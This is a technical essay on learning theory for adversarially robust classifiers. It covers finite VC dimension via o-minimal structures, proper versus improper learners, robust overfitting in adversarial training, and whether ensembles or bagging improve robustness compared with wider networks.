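A condition of this kind is a *first-order formula over the real numbers*. Such formulas combine polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "there is a real number" and "for every real number". They can describe the robust loss of any network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. But they can't describe a sigmoid unit, which uses the exponential function. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, cover both with a concept from mathematical logic. An *o-minimal structure* is a collection of sets of real numbers, pairs of real numbers, triples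 and so on, known as *definable* sets, with four properties:

- Every set that polynomial equations and inequalities describe is definable.
- Unions, intersections, complements and products of definable sets are definable.
- If we drop a coordinate from every point of a definable set, the resulting set (its *projection*) is definable.
- Every definable set of single real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals.

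The last property excludes the sine function on the whole line, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995) point out in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* that the class that labels x positive when sin(xy) ≥ 0 has infinite VC dimension, even though y is its only parameter.

The exponential function does fit into an o-minimal structure. Kratsios and colleagues show that the same is true of standard fully connected and convolutional networks, and of transformers with a fixed input length. They prove that every such architecture has finite VC dimension, even with no limit on the size of the weights. For robust learning, the argument takes four steps:

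1. The set of all pairs (w, z) for which the network with weights w labels z as +1 is definable.
2. The set of all (w, x, y, z) for which z lies in U(x) and the network gives z a label other than y is therefore also definable, as long as the perturbation sets are. Norm balls are definable.
3. Dropping z leaves the set of all (w, x, y) for which the network makes a robust mistake on (x, y). This set is definable because it is a projection.
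4. The robust loss class therefore consists of one definable set of examples for each w, and all these sets come from a single definable set. Every family of this kind has finite VC dimension.

Suppose the network has only one weight, w. For each example, the values of w that lead to a robust mistake form a finite union of points and intervals, and o-minimality guarantees a bound B on their number that holds for every example. With m examples there are at most 2Bm endpoints, which cut the line of possible weights into at most 4Bm + 1 pieces. The pattern of mistakes is constant on each piece. Shattering m examples requires 2^m patterns, so 2^m ≤ 4Bm + 1, which bounds m. With more weights, the number of pieces still grows only polynomially with m.

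Steps 1 and 4 are published results. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) traces the result behind step 4 to early work connecting machine learning with model theory, a branch of logic. Steps 2 and 3 only apply the defining properties, but Kratsios and colleagues don't carry them out and mention robust learning only as future work.

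Their theorem does cover the robust case if we treat the robust loss itself as a network. They allow any definable function as a unit. We can therefore use a single unit that takes the example (x, y) as its input and w as its weights, and outputs 1 if the network makes a robust mistake and 0 otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 show that this unit is definable. The theorem then gives a sample size of

C·(K + log(1/δ))/ε²

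With that many examples, there is probability at least 1 − δ that the robust training error is within ε of the robust risk for every setting of the weights. C is a universal constant, and K depends only on the architecture and the perturbation sets. RERM therefore learns the class in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

The conclusion also holds if we allow only some weight settings, such as those below a norm limit, since removing hypotheses can't raise the VC dimension of the loss class. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* gives a condition for proper learning that requires finite VC dimension for both the class itself and the *margin class*, whose sets contain the inputs at which an adversary can change a hypothesis's label. These sets are also projections, so the same steps show that fixed architectures meet the condition.

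The argument needs a well-behaved adversary. It fails even for half-planes, which are networks with one unit, if the perturbation sets can be arbitrary sets of points on a circle. Rotating an image by a limited angle or changing its brightness doesn't cause this problem, because the resulting sets are definable.

### How large the finite number is

The theorem gives no value for K, but for a ReLU network we can find one by counting. Suppose the network has n inputs, N hidden units and W weights, and the adversary may change each input by up to r. Once we fix which hidden units are active, the output is a linear function of the perturbed input z. On an example labelled +1, the adversary wants to minimize this function over a region with flat sides, and the minimum lies at a corner.

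Each corner is where n boundary planes meet. These are chosen from N + 2n planes, one for each hidden unit and two for each input, so there are at most 2^(N+2n) ways to choose them. There are also at most 2^N patterns of active units. The robust loss on one example therefore depends only on the signs of about 2^(2N+2n) polynomials in the weights, ignoring a much smaller factor.

Goldberg and Jerrum proved that if the signs of s polynomials of degree at most D in W parameters determine membership in the sets of a class, its VC dimension is below

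2W·log₂(8e·D·s)

The logarithm of the huge number of polynomials is of order N + n, so the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at most of order W·(N + n). This calculation applies their theorem to a case they didn't consider. Their more general result for formulas with quantifiers gives a polynomial bound for the robust loss of networks with piecewise polynomial units, but not sigmoid units.

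For comparison, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) quotes bounds on the ordinary VC dimension of networks with L layers. This dimension is at least of order L·W·log(W/L) for some architectures and at most of order L·W·log W for all.

A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that takes a 32-by-32 colour image (3,072 numbers) as input has about 3.1 million weights. With L = 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the ordinary bound is about 130 million. The bound on the robust loss class, with its constants included, is about 50 billion. For changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the general bound of order d·log k for finite perturbation sets is about 1.7 trillion.

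Hanneke and Shaeiri's improper learner needs a number of examples proportional to the ordinary VC dimension, so its guarantee is hundreds of times better here than RERM's. But both guarantees are upper bounds, and RERM may need far fewer examples than its bound, so the comparison doesn't show that a gap exists.

In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Qi and Wilder (2019) claim a much smaller bound for networks whose units output only a sign. For a network with W connections, they bound the VC dimension of the robust loss class by order W·log W, the same as the ordinary bound. Their proof appears incomplete because it considers the adversary's effect on each first-layer unit separately.

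Knowing which units the adversary can switch on or off is not enough to decide whether a network is robustly correct, as two small networks show. Let x = 0 and r = 1, and let each network answer +1 only when both of its first-layer units fire. In network A, the units fire at z > 0.5 and at z < −0.5. In network B, they fire at z > 0.5 and at z > 0.6. The adversary can switch each of the four units on or off, so the unit-by-unit description is the same for both networks. But z = 1 makes both units of B fire, while no z makes both units of A fire. If the correct label is −1, A is therefore robustly correct and B is not. The definability argument still gives a finite VC dimension for such networks, but the rate that Qi and Wilder claim needs another proof.

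A stronger adversary can also make the loss class simpler. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that for any class on strings of n bits, the robust loss class has VC dimension at most 2 if the adversary may flip up to n − 1 bits. A hypothesis that is robustly correct on two different strings with the same label must give that label to every string, because the two perturbation sets together contain all strings. Even a very large network then has a simple robust loss class, since almost none of its hypotheses are robustly correct on any string.

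### A small network with a large gap

The averaging argument of Montasser and colleagues also applies to a ReLU network, although their 2019 paper doesn't include this example. The network has n = 3m inputs and two hidden units for each input, with outputs max(0, z_i − p_i) and max(0, p_i − z_i), which add up to |z_i − p_i|. The network's output is the sum over all inputs, which is 0 at z = p and positive everywhere else, so the network labels p as −1 and every other point as +1.

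Only the n numbers p_i are trainable. Two norm limits keep each p_i between −1 and 1 and the sum of their absolute values at most m + 1/4. No hypothesis labels two points −1, so the VC dimension is 1.

Let the adversary change each coordinate of an input by up to 1. For each i from 1 to n, let x_i be the point whose i-th coordinate is −1/2 and whose other coordinates are 0, with label +1. The network makes a robust mistake on x_i exactly when the adversary can move x_i to p. The adversary can always match the other coordinates of p, so this happens exactly when p_i is at most 1/2.

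To be robustly correct on k of these examples, the network needs k coordinates above 1/2, and the limit on the sum allows at most 2m such coordinates. Every hypothesis is therefore vulnerable on at least m of the 3m examples, as in the class H_m. For every set T of 2m examples, some hypothesis is robustly correct on all of T, because setting p_i = 1/2 + 1/(8m) for the examples in T and p_i = 0 for the rest exactly meets the limit.

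By the averaging argument, for every proper learner with m examples there is a set T on which its expected robust risk is at least 1/4. An improper learner can label everything +1 without seeing any data. This rule has robust risk 0 on every realizable distribution, for the same reason as with the class H.

With 3,072 inputs, m is 1,024, so a proper learner can have an expected robust risk of 1/4 even after 1,024 examples. The gap is finite, because RERM learns the class from enough examples. But proper learners need a number of examples that grows in proportion to n, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1 and the improper learner needs no examples. So no bound that depends only on the VC dimension can cover proper learning for every architecture, even with norm-ball perturbations.

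The table compares the two VC dimensions for the classes discussed so far.

| Class | Adversary | Ordinary VC dimension | VC dimension of the robust loss class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-spaces in n dimensions | Norm ball | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| ReLU network with L layers | Changes each input by up to r | At most of order L·W·log W | At most of order W·(N + n) |
| Network that labels one point −1, with the norm limits | Changes each input by up to 1 | 1 | Between 2n/3 and 2n |
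| Any network on n-bit strings | Flips up to n − 1 bits | Depends on the network | At most 2 |

### What a standard network would have to share with the counterexample

The construction above depends on an artificial network, with nearly all of its weights frozen and no trainable bias at the output. If the network could add 1 to its output, it would label everything +1, and a proper learner could return that hypothesis on all these distributions. The construction also needs the norm limit, because without it a hypothesis could place p far from all the examples.

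A standard architecture would need two features to have a large gap of this kind. The first is that its hypotheses can err at many different places near each input, in enough combinations to make the robust loss class much richer than the hypothesis class. A single point of error can be enough if the perturbation sets overlap, as they do in the example. Otherwise, a hypothesis has to err at separate points or in a thin region that passes through many perturbation sets.

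The second feature is that the class has no good substitute for a majority vote of its members. Every hypothesis must be vulnerable on a substantial part of the possible data, so that a proper learner has to guess where the data lie. Many network classes lack this feature when the number of points is moderate. Gao and colleagues study classes that can *robustly interpolate* m points: for any m well-separated points and any labels, some hypothesis gives the right label throughout the ball around each point. If the 2019 construction has at most m centres, such a class contains a hypothesis that is robust at all of them. A proper learner that knows the centres can return this hypothesis, so the averaging argument fails.

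Gao and colleagues prove that a class with this ability must have a VC dimension of at least order m·n, where n is the input dimension. Some networks with a VC dimension of order m·log m can fit any m points if the fit need not be robust. For 10,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, and with constants set to 1, the two values are about 31 million and 130,000. Robust interpolation doesn't guarantee that RERM generalizes, since a hypothesis that is robust on the sample may still be vulnerable at new points.

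A larger network can also represent the majority vote of some smaller ones. If three ReLU networks have outputs f_1, f_2 and f_3, their majority vote is +1 exactly where the median of the three outputs is positive. A few extra ReLU units can compute the median, so a ReLU network a little over three times as large can represent the vote. A learner that outputs this network is improper for the original architecture but proper for the larger one. The same question then arises for the larger architecture, where a learner would have to compete with the best of the larger networks.

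Other evidence about standard networks concerns *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on a sample. If the robust losses have low Rademacher complexity, robust training error is close to true robust error for all weights at once. For networks with bounded weight matrices, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) gives an upper bound without an adversary that grows only logarithmically with the input dimension n, and a lower bound with an adversary that contains a factor of √n. For n = 3,072, √n is about 55 and ln n about 8.

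This suggests that RERM may need more data than ordinary ERM, but it doesn't prove a gap between proper and improper learners. A lower bound on Rademacher complexity limits one method of proof, and a proper learner can succeed without uniform convergence, as on the unit square. The extra complexity depends on the norms used to measure perturbations and weights. For linear models, *Concave Certificates* (2026) bounds it by a term proportional to the perturbation size and the weight limit, and for some combinations of norms this term doesn't depend on the dimension.

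It appears to be an open question whether, under norm-ball perturbations, proper learners need many more samples than improper ones for a standard architecture with all its weights trainable. Proving that they do would mean showing it for every proper learner, including one that selects smooth or large-margin networks among those that fit the data equally well. The gap could be ruled out by finding a proper learner, not necessarily plain RERM, whose sample size is close to that of bagging.

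## Voting, width and adversarial training in practice

Whether a learner is proper depends on the hypothesis class, so we have to choose a class before we can call a practical training method proper or improper. The usual choice is the set of all classifiers that one architecture can represent as its weights vary. Training one network with that architecture and using it as the predictor is then proper learning, whatever the training procedure.

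Adversarial training of that network is approximately RERM over the class. For each training image, an attack algorithm searches for an allowed perturbation that raises the network's loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back to the nearest allowed image whenever a step leaves the perturbation set. The match is approximate because the attack can miss the worst perturbation and the loss is a smooth substitute for the number of robust mistakes.

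Gradient descent may also fail to find the best weights. For wide enough ReLU networks, though, Gao and colleagues proved that at some point in training the loss under the chosen attack comes within ε of the lowest robust loss available near the initial weights. The guarantee covers only the training examples and the attack used in training, so it doesn't imply that the network is robust on new examples.

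### Which practices leave the class

| Practice | What it outputs | Is the output in the class of one fixed architecture? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping | The weights from an earlier point in training | Yes |
| Weight averaging | One network whose weights are the average of several sets of weights | Yes |
| Ensemble of k networks | The average or majority vote of k predictions | Usually not, but a network k times as wide can represent an average of scores |
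| Randomized smoothing | The label that one network gives most often to noisy copies of the input | Usually not |
| Training a wider network | One network of the larger architecture | It is in the wider class, but usually not in the narrower one |

Early stopping is proper, but it isn't RERM. The robust training error usually keeps falling after the stopping point, so the chosen network doesn't minimize it.

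Weight averaging is often called "self-ensembling", as in *MEAT* (2024), although it averages weights rather than predictions. The two give the same result for a linear model but can differ a lot for a ReLU network. For example, suppose two one-unit networks output max(0, z) and max(0, −z). Averaging their weights, 1 and −1, gives a network that always outputs 0, while averaging their outputs gives |z|/2.

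An ensemble that averages the scores of k networks can be written as a single network k times as wide. We place the k networks side by side, set the weights between them to zero, and average their scores in the last layer.

The bagging proofs are about majority votes, but most neural ensembles average probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and three networks assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 to the correct one. The majority vote is right, but the average is 0.43, so the averaged prediction is wrong. An adversary can sometimes defeat an average by making one network confidently wrong.

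Randomized smoothing runs one network on many noisy copies of an input. This removes errors that cover a small share of the input's neighbourhood, much like the smoothing step that Ashtiani and colleagues add to RERM. Bagging instead removes errors that different hypotheses make in different places, however much of the neighbourhood each error covers.

Training a wide network is improper learning if the network only has to match the best narrow network, and proper learning if it has to match the best wide one.

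### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually doesn't hurt performance on new data, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed each colour value of a pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The error on test images under a 10-step PGD attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. The robust test error then rose to 51.4% while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting* and found it on every data set they tried.

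| Data set | Allowed change in brightness levels | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. They also tried choosing the stopping point with 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images. For a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test set.

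With early stopping, plain adversarial training had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation did not match early stopping, giving final errors between 48.8% and 55.2% on the smaller network. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

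Rice and colleagues also varied the width of the network. The lowest robust test error kept falling as the networks got wider, but at every width the error at the end of training was well above its lowest value. Larger classes therefore reached a lower minimum error but still showed robust overfitting.

The 8.2-point gap on CIFAR-10 between the early-stopped network and the final one comes from continuing to minimize the robust training loss, which is what makes adversarial training resemble RERM. Staying inside the class doesn't cause the gap, because both networks belong to the same class, and a proper rule with a small validation set can find one about as good as the early-stopped network.

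Robust overfitting persists in recent experiments. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation sizes, with a much smaller effect at 2 brightness levels than at 8. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a ResNet-18 classifies robustly at its best point in training but not at the end. The final network still classifies most of them correctly without perturbation, but its accuracy on them drops steeply as the perturbation grows.

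This resembles the classes built from private points, whose hypotheses are right at each centre and wrong somewhere near it. But the proofs for voting also require different hypotheses to err in different places, and comparing two moments in one training run doesn't show whether they do.

According to *MEAT*, weight averaging doesn't fully prevent robust overfitting, because the networks from late in training have overfitted and their weights distort the average. The paper's method takes the median of the past weights instead, which also gives a network in the same class.

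More data also helps. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an experiment that added artificial images from three kinds of generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Only those from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, prevented robust overfitting. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites later work in which the low quality of artificial images limited the benefit of adding more.

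*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) calls the cause of robust overfitting "still debated" and mentions a widespread belief that the data sets are too small. We would expect extra data to help adversarial training if proper learners need more data than improper ones, but we would expect it to help any learner, so an improvement wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

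### Ensembles under attack

In an experiment to test whether voting helps, the attack must target the ensemble's combined prediction, because a perturbation that fools one network may not fool the ensemble. The experiment must also compare the ensemble with a single larger network that uses the same amount of compute, because training and running k networks takes about k times as much compute as one.

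Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) met both conditions in *Strength in Numbers*, measuring the budget in parameters. They used CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels and attacked each ensemble's averaged prediction as if it came from one network. The larger network had roughly as many parameters as two standard networks. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps of PGD.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
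| --- | --- |
| One standard network | 44% |
| One larger network | 47% |
| Two standard networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two standard networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

The separately trained pair is the closest of these to bagging, although both networks trained on the same data. It beat one standard network by 3 points and did no better than one larger network. (Under a different 500-step attack it did 2 points better than the larger network, but an adversary would use the more damaging attack.)

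The jointly trained pair was the most robust, but its training is less like bagging. In joint training, the attack searches for perturbations that fool the average of the two networks, and gradient descent updates both networks to correct the average's errors. This is adversarial training of one wide network whose two halves have no connections between them. It therefore approximates RERM over the class of all such pairs and is proper relative to that class.

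Networks trained jointly as an ensemble don't have to be good classifiers individually. In one ensemble of four, the individual networks had accuracies between 49% and 79% on unperturbed images and between 24% and 44% under the strongest attack, while the ensemble reached 88% on unperturbed images and 50% under that attack. Bagging instead takes a vote among hypotheses that each fit their own subsample robustly.

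These experiments predate AutoAttack, a set of attacks now used as a standard test, and a stronger attack might change the order. Grefenstette and colleagues also chose the point in training where each model did best on the test set.

More recent experiments don't settle the comparison. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three small ResNet-20 networks together on CIFAR-10, giving each network's training more weight on images on which the other two disagreed. The ensemble was 51.75% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 47.71% for the best earlier ensemble method they tested. Adding a fourth network raised accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

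Part of that gain doesn't depend on the new weighting. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the best earlier method reached 51.44% accuracy and Li and colleagues' full method reached 59.25%. When they removed their new loss terms and simply trained each network on images that fool the whole ensemble, accuracy was still 56.36%. They did not compare the ensemble with a single larger network or say whether the test attacks targeted the averaged prediction.

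*Two is Better than One* (2025) comes closer to bagging in that it uses different parts of the training data to make the members of an ensemble. But it uses these parts only to choose which connections to remove from the networks, and then trains the ensemble on the entire data set, so the members are not RERMs on separate subsamples.

For models that combine language and images, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that an ensemble of image encoders is only about as robust as its weakest member. The encoders supply features to a language model and don't vote on a label, so this isn't evidence against majority voting.

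Some of the best results for bagging and boosting with adversarial training come from models other than neural networks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) applies both techniques to decision trees that detect intrusions into computer networks. The attack success rate was 56% for ordinary models, 25% for adversarially trained ones and 3% for the ensemble. These are transferable attacks, which an attacker can develop on one model and use on another, so the 3% doesn't measure how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

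Researchers have also compared one large network with several small ones on ordinary accuracy, without an adversary. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, found that an ensemble of sixteen thin networks reached 82.52% on CIFAR-100, while one wide network with the same total number of parameters reached 80.6%. But Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one larger network can reproduce an ensemble's benefits for estimating uncertainty and handling data from a different distribution.

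### Is bagging a form of overparameterization?

An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest interpreting binomial bagging as a form of overparameterization, since it adds capacity by combining many RERMs instead of enlarging one model. They support this with research on the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires and on ensembles of simplified networks, but write that "no formal equivalence follows" from these connections.

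The result on smooth fits is the *law of robustness* of Bubeck and Sellke. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L of a function, which limits how fast its output can change. If we move the input by a distance r, the output changes by at most L·r, so a function that fits the training data with a small L is also robust on the training data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, summarize the law as a requirement for far more parameters than fitting the data alone would take. For m examples with noisy labels in n dimensions, a model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must have L of at least about

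√(mn/p)

up to logarithmic factors. This holds for distributions that behave like high-dimensional Gaussians. To keep L bounded, p must be of order mn, which is about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with 3,072 numbers each.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches the noise in m labels with probability at most about e^(−c·mn/L²), for some constant c. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least of order mn/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

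An average of k networks with p/k parameters each is also a model with p parameters, so the law gives the same lower bound for the ensemble as for a single network with p parameters. This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's suggestion. But the law gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth function in either case, and a smooth fit to the training data can still fail on new examples.

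More and colleagues connect the law to robustness on new examples. They consider all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L and outputs between −1 and 1, and measure errors by their squares. On a training example, a perturbation of size r changes the prediction by at most L·r, so

robust training loss ≤ (√(training loss) + L·r)²

If the label noise has variance σ², no function has a robust test loss below σ². A smooth function that fits the noise must therefore do worse on new examples than on the training data. With σ² = 0.25, a training loss of 0.01 and L·r = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04, so the robust test loss is at least 0.21 higher.

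The inequality doesn't explain why overfitting is worse in adversarial training, because setting r to 0 in the same example gives a larger guaranteed gap, 0.24. More and colleagues work with a more general lower bound on L, of order m^(1/n), which holds for distributions of any shape on a bounded region. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1.004 with the constant set to 1, so it barely restricts L. When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on r. Their class contains all sufficiently smooth functions, whether or not a particular network can represent them, so these results don't compare voting with width.

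Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) provide a closer analogy in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training changes only the last layer. If each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, it can fit the data exactly, and training selects the exact fit with the smallest weights. They prove that the average of infinitely many such networks is the same function as a single infinitely wide one. A finite ensemble is, with high probability, close to a single network with the same total number of parameters.

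Their experiments on housing prices showed the same pattern. The ensemble differed substantially from a single large model when each member had fewer hidden units than there were examples, and the difference shrank when each member had more. The change was less sharp for neural networks whose layers were all trainable.

This result might explain why Grefenstette and colleagues' separately trained pair did no better than one larger network, but it doesn't cover their setting or bagging. Dern and colleagues study regression without an adversary, and all members of their ensembles train on the same data. Each member fits every training example exactly, so the average does too. In binomial bagging, each example is missing from half of the subsamples, and the proof depends on how the vote performs on examples its members did not train on. Dern and colleagues also cite several studies in which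 bagging made ensembles of neural networks worse.

In the worst case, training a wider network may also not be equivalent to voting over narrower ones. If the rule that labels everything +1 is added to H, the class contains a perfect predictor, but RERM can still return a vulnerable one. Similarly, a wider architecture can represent the votes of narrower networks, but training it need not find them. Bagging's guarantee depends on fitting each voter to a random subsample, not just on the vote lying in a larger class. Gradient descent might tend to find good predictors among those that fit equally well, but that would be a property of gradient descent on particular data.

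### From the theorems to trained networks

The theorems don't show that proper learning causes robust overfitting. The impossibility theorem is about the worst distribution for each learner, so it doesn't determine how a learner will do on a particular data set such as CIFAR-10. For a fixed architecture with norm-ball perturbations, definability keeps the gap between proper and improper learners finite, and nobody has shown a large gap for a standard architecture. Robust overfitting is consistent with such a gap, but it would also occur if adversarial training were a poor way to choose from a class that contains good networks. The success of early stopping shows that this is at least part of the explanation.

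The positive theorem for bagging is also far from practice. It bounds the expected robust risk of binomial bagging by 60d/m, where m is the number of training examples. For linear classifiers on images with 3,072 numbers, d is 3,073. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 3.7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. For networks, d is usually much larger.

In the realizable case, the proof also requires every voter to be correct on all perturbations of its own training examples, which exact RERM ensures. Adversarial training only corrects the errors its attack finds, so a network might misclassify a perturbation of an image it trained on.

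Montasser proved that bagging needs on the order of d* RERM calls for some classes. For half-spaces through the origin in 3,072 dimensions, d* is 3,072, so the general guarantee would require thousands of calls. Neural ensembles usually have two to four members. A vote that small might still work well on real data, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either 2026 bagging learner on neural networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose future work on whether combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way can improve robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting.

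An informative experiment would use one data set and one base architecture, and compare at least these models:

- one base network with early stopping on held-out images
- a majority vote of N base networks that all train on the full data set, with different initial weights
- a majority vote of N base networks that each train on a random half of the data, as in binomial bagging
- one wider network with the same total number of parameters and the same amount of training computation

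*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that settings chosen for a small network can make a wide one less robust, so the wider network would need its own tuning. Every model should also have the option of early stopping, and the results should include the error at the end of training, since a vote might reduce robust overfitting without improving on the best early-stopped network.

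The attack would have to target the majority vote itself. The vote has no useful gradient, so the attacker could follow the gradient of the networks' average score and also run a gradient-free search, such as the one in AutoAttack.

For each test image, it would be useful to measure the largest fraction of networks that any single perturbation fools, and the fraction that can each be fooled by some perturbation, which may differ between networks. The bagging proofs bound the average of a quantity like the first. If the two fractions are almost equal, the networks share their weak points and voting can't help much. If the first is much smaller, a vote should be much more robust than its members. Researchers who study ensembles already measure something similar when they test whether attacks on one member also fool the others, as Li and colleagues did.

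If the vote over networks trained on random halves of the data beat both the vote over full-data networks and the wider network, that would be evidence that subsampling itself helps. If the wider network did equally well, extra capacity would be enough to explain the gain. Training on half the data could also weaken each network so much that the vote does worse than a single network.

None of these outcomes would show whether a good predictor must lie outside the base architecture's class. To investigate, we could train one base network to imitate the vote, which is called distillation. If that network were as robust as the vote, then training the vote and distilling it would together be a proper learner with the vote's performance, and there would be no need to leave the class on that data set. If it were less robust, the class might lack a good substitute for the vote, or the imitation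 might have failed for other reasons. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* is about why learning from a robust network can fail to produce another robust network.
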